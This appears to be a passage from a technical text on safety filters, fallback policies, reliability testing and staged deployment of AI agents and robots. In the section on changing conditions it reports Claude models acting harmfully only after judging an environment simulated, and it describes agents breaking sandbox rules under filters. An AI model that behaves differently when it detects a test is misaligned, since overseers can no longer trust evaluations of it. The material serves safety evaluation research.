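A designer can avoid calculating all the recoverable states by supplying one fallback policy and checking whether it would work. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares several such methods. In model predictive shielding, the filter simulates the main policy for one time step, followed by the fallback. If the simulated agent stays safe throughout and ends in a state where it can remain safe, the filter allows the main policy to act for that step. Otherwise, the fallback takes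 over immediately. This should be safe because the previous check simulated switching to the fallback at this point.

The arrangement resembles the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It pairs a simple controller that engineers have verified with a complex one that performs well but nobody can fully verify. Safety depends on the simple controller, the switch between the two and the model used in the check, so the complex controller can be a neural network that nobody understands.

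These filters can be too cautious, because they reject an action if the fallback would be unsafe after it, even when the main policy might be safe without the fallback. Suppose a car at 15 m/s is 27 m from a stopped lorry on a good surface, the next lane is free, and the main policy selects a lane change. The only fallback is to brake in a straight line, which takes about 26 m. If the car continues for another tenth of a second, it has 25.5 m left, so the filter rejects the lane change and brakes. A method called gatekeeper also considers switching to the fallback later. It allows the lane change because the car could complete it and then brake in the free lane. A better fallback also makes a filter less cautious. *Human-AI Safety* (2024), which extends the theory of safety filters to generative AI, notes that a filter with an ineffective fallback has to intervene often.

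Switching to a fallback plan can also fail. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes a controller that always keeps a fallback plan ready in case its perception fails. The paper's proof that a plan will remain available assumes that the monitor never misses a perception fault. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that the logic for handing over between redundant systems can introduce its own failures, which research on safety algorithms tends to neglect.

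### When more lookahead is worth the delay

An agent should search further ahead if it expects to gain more from a better choice than it loses from the delay. This is the value of information again, except that the agent gets the information by computing instead of by checking. Suppose an agent is sure that action A is worth 10. It estimates that action B is worth 8, but another 100 milliseconds of search will show that B is worth either 14 or 2, with equal probability. Searching and then choosing the better action has an expected value of 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 10 = 12, which is 2 more than choosing A now. The agent should search if the 100-millisecond delay reduces the value of acting by less than 2.

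A looks better, but searching further under it would gain nothing. Mitchell, Ruml and colleagues (2019) built a search method on this observation in *Real-Time Planning as Decision-Making under Uncertainty*. It allocates a fixed number of search steps to where they most reduce the expected loss from choosing the wrong action. In random decision trees and sliding-tile puzzles, it made better use of those steps than earlier methods. They also describe two older algorithms, DTA* and Mo'RTS, that compare the expected benefit of more search with a penalty for the time it takes.

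A moving vehicle also has a hard deadline for planning. At 12 m/s, the car in the braking example needs 30 m to stop at 3 m/s². With 40 m of clear view, it has 10 m to spare and can keep calculating for another 0.83 seconds before it has to brake. At 14 m/s, it has almost no time to spare. Slowing down therefore gives the planner more time and shortens the stopping distance.

An approximate answer on time is often better than an exact one that arrives late. Lee describes a walking robot whose controller does only one round of optimisation per update, so it can replan about 90 times a second. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, combines a large neural network that takes 177 milliseconds to propose a robot arm's next ten movements with a filter that checks each movement in about 2 milliseconds, just before the arm makes it.

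Designers must also decide what the agent does when time runs out. If it has a recent plan that is still valid, it can carry out the next step. *Physical AI* (2026) describes giving each batch of planned actions an expiry time, after which the agent must check them again or use a fallback. The worst default is to carry out an unchecked action. Agarwal's filter does this when it can't find any movement that satisfies its constraints, so Agarwal doesn't claim that the arm is guaranteed to avoid the hazard.

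A system that is fast enough on average can still miss deadlines. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026), a person operated a real humanoid robot through a filter, and the control program had 20 milliseconds to finish each cycle. Cycles took about 9 milliseconds on average, but the slowest took 36.8, and 461 recorded cycles missed the deadline.

### What filters cost on physical robots

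Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, trained a robot hand to turn a knife, a wineglass, a lightbulb and a rubber duck into requested positions. A second network then learned to make small corrections that prevent drops. The hand attempted 1,200 positions in each condition. Agarwal's arm placed small objects while a person moved a bottle or box across its path, with 16 attempts in each condition. The table compares both robots with and without their filters:

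| Robot | Harm without filter | Harm with filter | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, objects located by motion capture | 16 drops | 4 drops | 95.2% | 91.5% |
| Hand, using only a wrist camera | 88 drops | 46 drops | 71.8% | 66.7% |
| Arm | 11 of 16 touched the hazard | 3 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

With motion capture, the filter prevented 12 drops but lost 44 successful positions, about 3.7 for each drop prevented. That is worthwhile for a full wineglass but not for a rubber duck, which accounted for 29 of the 44 lost positions. Designers can adjust the trade-off without retraining because the network takes a setting for how strongly to avoid corrections.

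The arm's results come from very few attempts. In simulation, Agarwal ran 624 attempts for each of six kinds of hazard movement. With the filter, the share of attempts that disturbed the hazard fell from 65.6% to 27.3%, and the share that succeeded without disturbing it rose from 29.4% to 50.4%. Overall task success was 62.9% without the filter and 61.4% with it.

A filter also depends on having an accurate location for the hazard. When Agarwal moved a hazard 25 mm without updating the filter, the filter kept 82% of its protective effect, but at 50 mm it kept only 28%. In six of 624 attempts in one test, the program that identifies the hazard returned a plausible but wrong name, so the filter protected a different object.

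The choice of fallback also affects task success. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) reports that, in a simulated task, holding still after an unsafe proposal lowered success by 21.4 percentage points, while retreating lowered it by 5.2. Chuang and colleagues used the simulated rubber duck to compare their small corrections with a filter that hands control to a separate fallback policy. Without a filter, the hand reached 92.1% of positions and dropped the duck in 9.1% of attempts. With small corrections, it reached 91.3% and dropped the duck in 4.5%. With the fallback policy, it reached 79.3% and dropped the duck in 8.2%. A hand that is already holding an object awkwardly may have no simple safe action to switch to.

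### The Cruise collision

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. Cruise (2024) released an investigation that it and its owner, General Motors, had commissioned, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

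Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably not have avoided the first impact either, because the pedestrian landed in the taxi's lane only 0.78 seconds earlier. The taxi's later movement had different causes. Its software chose how to respond to a collision based on estimated severity. After a severe collision, it made an emergency stop and stayed in place. After a milder one, it moved to the outermost lane, away from traffic.

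Just before the impact, the laser scanners detected little of the pedestrian except a raised leg pointing towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the taxi, classified the frontal collision as a side impact and chose the milder response. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but because of a map error, the software determined that it was not. The taxi set off again and reached 12 km/h. It stopped only because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a fault requiring an immediate stop. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

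Pulling over is usually a sensible fallback, because a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash. But it is safe only if nobody is under the car, and the software acted on its best guess about the impact without establishing whether anyone was. Suppose dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as the added danger from staying stopped in the lane. Then the car should move only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 0.1%. It is hard to be that sure after a collision with an object whose position is uncertain.

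Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025), the US road safety regulator's closing summary, the company said the updated version would have kept the car still in this case. Staying still can also be the wrong choice. Waymo's taxis blocked junctions by doing so during the San Francisco power cut. If the right fallback depends on the situation, the system must choose it using the same kind of judgement that may just have failed.

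### Limits for software agents

Software agents can often pause between steps, which makes some of these protections easier to apply. The protections can still reduce task success, as AMV-Guard's checks of remembered facts did in AppWorld.

In a dry run, a command lists the changes it would make without making them. A filter can compare this list with the task and block the command if they don't match, for example if the task is to tidy a test environment and the list includes a live volume. Conditions may change between the dry run and the real one, so the real command should stop if its effects would differ from the list. Like a trial on a copy, a dry run doesn't show whether anyone needs the data.

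A spending limit caps the losses that pass through payments. It doesn't prevent the $50,000 loss in the database example, because the deletion requires no payment. An agent that can delete things needs other limits, such as a maximum number of records per command. Each action must also leave the agent a safe way to continue within its limits. Suppose an agent may spend $1,000 on a trip and buys a non-refundable outward ticket for $600, when the return costs $500. The purchase is within the limit, but the remaining $400 doesn't cover the return. A filter that applied the condition for safe actions would reject the outward ticket.

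A staged rollout applies a change to a few cases first and continues only if nothing goes wrong. In the example of the 1,000 databases, the agent has two theories about how the company names them. The first has a 90% chance of being true and implies that none of the databases is live. The second has a 10% chance and implies that one in five is. Deleting them all at once loses $902,000 on average. A staged plan deletes 20, waits until the agent would have heard about any damage, and deletes the other 980 only if there was none. If the second theory is true, the first 20 include a live database 99% of the time, so the agent nearly always stops after losing about $200,000 instead of $9.9 million. On average, the staged plan gains about $59,000.

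This works because one mistaken theory would affect every database. If each database had an independent 2% chance of being live, 20 harmless deletions would be no evidence about the rest, and the agent would lose an average of $902 on each further deletion.

In the first stage, the agent could ask a person about the first 50 databases before deleting any and, only if all 50 are test copies, delete the other 950 without asking. If the two theories are the only possibilities, this plan is worth about $89,400, compared with $78,000 for asking about all 1,000. The chance that the second theory is true and all 50 turn out to be test copies anyway is about 1 in 700,000.

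## Testing whether the agent's choices are reliable

Before the company lets the agent delete databases on its own, it needs to know how often the agent will choose badly. Asking a person about the first 50 databases only tests a theory about how the company names them, and the agent may still skip a check or misread the evidence on the 51st.

### What a test has to show

A developer has to show that the agent's predicted values match its results, that the agent stops or asks when it should, and that its severe failures are rare enough for the stakes. Most benchmarks report an average success rate, which measures all three poorly.

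*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) proposes measuring consistency, robustness, predictability and safety separately. Suppose one agent always completes the same 70 of 100 tasks, while another has a 70% chance of completing each of them. Both succeed 70% of the time on average, but users can learn which tasks to give the first agent. If an agent's success rate on a task is p, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². Averaged over the tasks, the first agent scores 1 and the second 0.16. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

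They left safety out of their overall score because an average hides rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a high average. For comparison, they cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that a test should cover the whole run as well as its result, because an agent may email a customer list to an outsider and still leave the server in the right state.

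Comparing predicted and actual averages works for common outcomes but can mislead when losses are rare. Suppose an agent gains $100 by deleting an unused database and loses $50,000 by deleting a live one. If it believes that 0.1% of the databases it deletes are live, it predicts an average gain of $49.90. If the true figure is 2%, the expected result is an average loss of $902. But 100 deletions would still have a 13% chance of including no live database, in which case the observed average would be a $100 gain, better than predicted. For severe failures, the developer should therefore count the failures themselves and, if there are none, calculate which failure rates are still plausible given the number of trials.

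To test whether the agent stops when it should, the developer needs both cases where it should act and cases where it should stop, as in the abstention benchmarks.

### The rule of three

If an agent fails in a share p of cases and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

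Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. It is slightly pessimistic for small samples. According to *Physical AI*, the exact bound is 13.9% after 20 clean trials, where the rule gives 15%, and 5.8% after 50, where it gives 6%. For the database example, the agent needs this many clean trials to show that its risk is below each break-even point:

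| What the company wants to justify | Highest acceptable risk | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Backing up and deleting, compared with doing nothing | 6.4% | 46 |
| Deleting without a backup, compared with doing nothing | 0.2% | about 1,500 |
| Deleting without a backup, compared with asking | 0.04% | about 7,500 |

A good agent can easily fail the 1,500-trial test. If its true risk is 0.1% per trial, half the limit, it has a 22% chance of completing all 1,500 trials without a failure.

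To show that the failure rate is below 0.2%, the developer needs about 1,500 trials if the agent never fails, or about 2,400 if it fails once. *CORE-RL* (2026) notes that the number grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit, and suggests adding trials only while a pass still looks feasible. The developer has to plan for added trials in advance, because each extra check of the results gives the agent another chance to pass by luck. *Physical AI* describes a sequential test that accounts for these repeated checks and needed up to 32% fewer trials in comparisons of robot policies.

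Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean record should change someone's estimate of the failure rate. After 520 trials without a failure, the odds that the rate is 0.5% rather than 1% are about 14 times what they were before. The odds that it is 0.05% rather than 0.1% are only 1.3 times what they were, because either rate would often produce no failures in 520 trials.

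A developer can learn more from each trial by choosing hard cases. In Kaur's example, 90% of unsafe systems fail a test that only 10% of safe ones fail. Passing it once multiplies the odds that a system is safe by nine. The same increase would take roughly 4,400 ordinary trials at the 0.1% rate.

In the database example, the developer could test the agent only on copies of live databases that look like test copies. If 2% of all databases are live and the agent deletes nearly every test copy, less than 0.2% of its deletions will hit live databases as long as it deletes fewer than about 10% of the live ones. Thirty trials without a deletion are enough to show that. This calculation depends on the 2% figure and on how closely the staged databases resemble the ones the agent will encounter.

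### Repeated scenarios and changing conditions

The rule of three assumes independent trials. Suppose the developer runs 30 scenarios 50 times each. If the agent always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the 1,500 trials contain only 30 independent results, and the upper bound is about 10% instead of 0.2%. Even a correlation of 0.1 between trials of the same scenario makes the 1,500 trials equivalent to about 254 independent ones, which gives a bound of 1.2%. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials can be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously.

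The bound also applies only under the conditions of the test. Suppose an agent deletes 5% of the live databases it examines. On a server where 2% of databases are live, it deletes one live database for every 1,000 databases it examines. On a server where 10% are live, it deletes one for every 200, although the agent has not changed. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that statistical certificates for agents depend on assumptions that audits do not test.

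An agent may also act differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In Anthropic's replications of its cybersecurity incidents, two newer Claude models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated. Kaur points out that if a model adopts one strategy whenever it detects a test, every trial measures that strategy. More trials then reveal little about how the model behaves outside tests.

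### Combining simulated and real trials

Developers can run many more trials in simulation than with a real robot, but the simulated results may be inaccurate. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder et al., 2025) combines the two by measuring the simulator's error on a few tasks and using it to correct the overall simulated result. Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated tasks. The developer repeats 50 of those tasks with the real robot, which succeeds in 80% of them, while the simulated robot succeeded in 88% of the same 50. The simulator overestimated success on those tasks by 8 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for all 1,000 tasks is 90 − 8 = 82%.

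Badithela and colleagues tested this with a robot arm that picked up and placed toy kitchen items. The method reduced the number of real trials needed by 20% to 25% when simulated and real scores were moderately correlated (0.59 and 0.72), but it gave no reduction when the correlation was about zero. Adding simulated trials helps only up to a point, because the size of the correction still depends on a few real trials.

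The 2026 "betting" method uses simulators in a different way. Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, start with a bank of simulators and give more weight to those that have predicted real results well. Before each real trial, the method bets on whether the score will be above or below the current estimate:

bet = λ × |simulators' prediction − current estimate| / predicted variance

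The bet is at most 1, and λ is a setting between 0 and 1 that makes bets smaller. After the trial, the new estimate is the average of all real scores so far, weighted by their bets.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the current estimate is 0.60, and the simulators predict 0.70 with a variance of 0.2. With λ = 1, the method bets 0.5 that the next score will be above 0.60. That score turns out to be 0.80. If the earlier bets add up to 4, the new estimate is (4 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.80) / 4.5, which is about 0.62. The method also keeps a running total called wealth, which starts at 1. The score was 0.20 above the old estimate, so wealth grows by 0.5 × 0.20, to 1.10.

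The simulated scores influence the average even though they are not included in it. Bets shrink as the estimate approaches the simulators' prediction, so later real results change the estimate less. This improves the estimate if the prediction is good and worsens it if the prediction is biased. Mahboob and colleagues prove that the method beats a plain average only if it reduces the variance by more than the square of the bias it adds.

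If the bets have no real advantage, the chance of wealth reaching 20 is at most 5%. Growing wealth is evidence that the simulators contain useful information, but the amount of wealth is not the probability that the estimate is better than a plain average.

Mahboob and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that moved a bucket to a target. Most banks of simulators gave a more accurate estimate of the placement error than a plain average of up to 30 real trials, but a deliberately biased bank did not. The simulators were generic probability distributions, not models of the robot, and all the comparisons reused the same 119 real trials. The method assumes independent trials, so the researchers switched the robot off and let it cool for at least a minute between attempts.

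Both methods estimate an average score, and developers still need real evidence about rare disasters. If a robot fails once in 1,000 real tasks, 50 real trials will probably include no failure, so the developer can't tell whether the simulator's failure rate is accurate.

### Estimating a new policy from old logs

A company that already runs an agent has records of its choices. Off-policy evaluation uses the records of one policy to estimate how well another would do. The classic method, importance weighting, multiplies each recorded result by

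probability that the new policy takes the action / probability that the old policy took it

and averages the products. Results of actions that the new policy would take more often therefore count for more.

Suppose the old policy asked a person about 900 of 1,000 databases, chosen at random, and backed up and deleted the other 100. The average results were $78 and $48. A new policy would choose each action half the time. Its weights are 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 for asking and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for backing up, so the estimate is

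(900 × 0.556 × 78 + 100 × 5 × 48) / 1,000 = $63

This is correct, since $63 is halfway between $78 and $48.

Suppose the new policy always deletes at once, which the old policy did only 0.2% of the time. A log of 1,000 cases then contains about two such deletions, each with a weight of 1/0.002 = 500. With two deletions, there is a 96% chance that both databases were test copies, which gives an estimate of +$100. If one was live, the estimate is −$24,950. The true value is −$902. The method is right on average over many logs but badly wrong for almost any single log. If the old policy never deleted at once, the log contains no information about what happens when a policy does.

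The problem gets worse in longer tasks because the weights multiply. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 recorded actions, that run has a weight of about a million.

Language models' replies have the same problem, since each reply is a long series of word choices. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) compared five versions of a system on 4,961 prompts. Importance weighting identified the better of two versions only 47% of the time, about as often as guessing, even after the weights were adjusted so that a few replies no longer dominated. The old version had rarely written the kind of reply that the new ones typically wrote. Generating new replies and scoring them with an automatic judge, corrected against a small set of trusted labels, identified the better version 94% of the time.

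An agent can't safely repeat a real deletion the way it can generate a new reply. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) instead trains a world model on the old policy's records and runs the new policy inside it. This avoids importance weights, but the estimate then depends on how accurately the world model predicts the results of actions the old policy rarely took.

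If the developer can restore an earlier state, the agent can rerun just the part that the log leaves open. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, tested this with an agent that ran commands in a sandbox. They wanted to know how often the agent would break the sandbox's rules if a filter refused risky commands and let it try something else. They had 7,200 runs without a filter. These show what happens up to the first refusal but not what the agent would do next. The researchers had decided in advance to reject a filter unless they could show that harm occurred in at most 25% of runs:

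| Share of runs with harm | Filter 1 | Filter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Range the log allows | 24.4–34.5% | 10.0–45.1% |
| Estimate after rerunning the blocked runs | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Live test | 28.8% | 16.5% |

The log alone was not enough to decide either case. The reruns and the live tests both led to rejecting the first filter and accepting the second. With the log already available, the reruns took half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to support both decisions.

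If the log records when each harmful act happened, evaluators can also put a tighter upper bound on how often harm occurs. For a filter that ends the run instead of allowing another try, Zhao and colleagues could show that harm occurred in at most 6.4% of runs with this timing, but only that it occurred in at most 15.9% without it, because they couldn't tell whether the filter would have stopped the agent in time.

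### Memphis, a simulation built from a real attempt

In October 2026, Ahmed and Khalil had GPT-6.1 Sol manage two workers in Cairo by chat over five shifts. It had 7,000 Egyptian pounds to make as many USB desk lamps as possible from parts. The workers could not do the wiring, so the model had to find a technician.

The agent made two lamps. By the third shift it had a working design, a small light mounted on a folding phone stand, but it had bought only one of the shop's five stands. Instead of buying the other four for 720 pounds, it sent parts for six more lights to a technician 75 minutes away, which cost 600 pounds in labour and 865 pounds in rides. It never found stands for those lights, and the second lamp stood on a piece of folded card. The workers reported spending only 3,045 pounds in total, about two thirds of it on transport.

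Some problems were outside the model's control. In 12 of 19 first requests, the shop didn't have the right item or enough of it, and about 60 calls and emails produced no usable quote. But Ahmed and Khalil concluded that the model's own decisions limited the result more.

They then built Memphis, a simulation that lets a developer run the first two shifts repeatedly. A language model plays the workers, shops and city, using a file of facts from the real attempt. Where the workers had not observed something, such as another shop's stock, the researchers separately drew a plausible value for each of five versions of the city.

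By default, the language model made the world too easy. In an early version, an agent taped light strips inside card tubes without testing the design, and every lamp worked. Ahmed and Khalil therefore told the model to cause setbacks at the rates they had recorded in Cairo. A separate program decides when a worker makes a mistake, because the language model produced only minor mistakes.

They ran the simulation with and without a one-page hint about where to buy parts and who could wire them:

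| Agent | Lamps without the hint | Lamps with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol (5 trials each) | 1.0 | 9.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (15 trials each) | 2.2 | 4.6 |

The results with the hint show that the task is feasible in the simulation, so much of Sol's difficulty without it probably came from not knowing where to find parts or how to organise the work. Ahmed and Khalil wrote the hint around Sol's mistakes, which may be why it helped Opus less. With the hint, Opus averaged 1.6 lamps in the first round of five trials and 6.2 in the third, so a single round could have been very misleading.

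Both agents often repeated mistakes from the real attempt. By the researchers' count, Sol bought too few stands or improvised them in 9 of 15 trials without the hint, and Opus stopped looking for a scarce part too early in 11 of 15. Stands are scarce in the simulation because they were scarce in Cairo, which partly explains the resemblance.

Ahmed and Khalil divide the simulator's error into three parts for use with the simulation lemma. One part is bias, the language model's departure from the facts it received. In one trial, a simulated technician refused three times to accept work that the facts allowed. Audits can catch such departures, but more real attempts would not reduce them.

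Estimation error comes from having few observations. Technicians missed their promised time in three of five real cases, which leaves a 90% interval for the true rate from 27% to 85%. To narrow it to about 10 percentage points either way, the researchers would need

1.645² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.1² ≈ 65 cases

At five cases per attempt, that would take 13 more weeks like the one in Cairo. It would produce an estimate of only one rate, with a margin of error far too wide to detect a 0.2% risk.

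None of the researchers' checks measures coverage error, which concerns situations the workers never observed. This error could matter a lot, because in Sol's trials without the hint, about a third of the log entries that named a business included one the real workers had never dealt with.

An audit against the fact file also can't reveal a mistake in the file itself. The file accidentally made only one technician ever late, so the technicians who wired the lights in Sol's trials kept all 20 of their promises. If this were corrected, Sol would lose about 0.04 lamps per trial with the hint if delays lasted up to an hour, but 1.2 to 2.3 lamps if they lasted two hours on the day of collection. Ahmed and Khalil have only one real attempt to compare with, and they say they have no evidence that scores in Memphis predict success with real workers.

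### Stress tests

A developer can also make a simulation deliberately difficult to see where an agent breaks down. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, did this with a grid game in which the agent has to collect three keys and leave through a door. It sees only the 25 squares around it, and up to 20% of what it sees may be wrong. Hazards spread, and the environment changes every 25 steps. After 100 steps, the agent's own abilities change too, so that its moves may fail more often. Each model played 50 games on each size of grid, and the table shows the share it won:

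| Model | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

No model won more than half of its games on any grid, though all of them are well behind the best models of late 2026. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka emphasise that the ranking changes with grid size. But with 50 games, each win rate has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points, and GPT-5 mini won only two more games than GPT-5.2 on the largest grid.

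They also varied one difficulty at a time and found that moderate noise or sudden relocation sometimes seemed to help, but they ran only five games per setting. Even five wins out of five are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, by the exact version of the rule of three. The tests are therefore more useful for finding weaknesses to investigate than for measuring how often an agent will fail.

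### Gradual release

No test reproduces every condition of real use, so a cautious company collects the remaining evidence while the agent can do little harm. The company can start with shadow running, in which the agent receives real requests and records what it would do, but a person makes the decision. If the agent would have deleted 1,500 databases and none was live, the company has as much evidence as from 1,500 trials without an error, collected under real conditions and at no risk. This holds only if the trials are independent and the person correctly identifies which databases are live.

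Shadow running works better for testing individual choices than for testing long tasks. Once the person does something different from what the agent proposed, the record no longer shows what would have followed the agent's choice. Zhao and colleagues had the same problem with refused commands.

Next, the company can give the agent narrow permissions. For example, it might allow the agent to delete databases on one server, and only after the agent has made a backup and successfully restored it. The agent needs only 46 trials without a mistake to show that its risk is below the 6.4% break-even point. The company can use this stage to collect the evidence it needs before allowing deletion without a backup, while a mistake costs $1,030 instead of $50,000.

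At each stage, the agent should record its predictions before it acts, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards. Suppose it gives each of 1,000 databases a probability of being live, and these add up to 2, meaning it expects about 2 live databases. If 8 turn out to be live, the agent was either very unlucky or overconfident, because with accurate, independent probabilities, 8 or more would occur only about once in 900 such batches. After a result like this, the company should withdraw permissions until it understands the cause. It should set this rule in advance, because a long run of successes makes it tempting to explain a bad result away.

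Some damage takes time to appear, such as the loss of the archive that the accountants open once a year. The company should count a deletion as harmless only after somebody has checked it or enough time has passed for any damage to appear.

Evidence that an agent is reliable can also stop applying when its model changes. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the model in their agent, the new model reproduced none of 99 logged runs, all of which the old model reproduced. A company that changes the model should therefore return the agent to shadow running, even if the new model scores higher on benchmarks.
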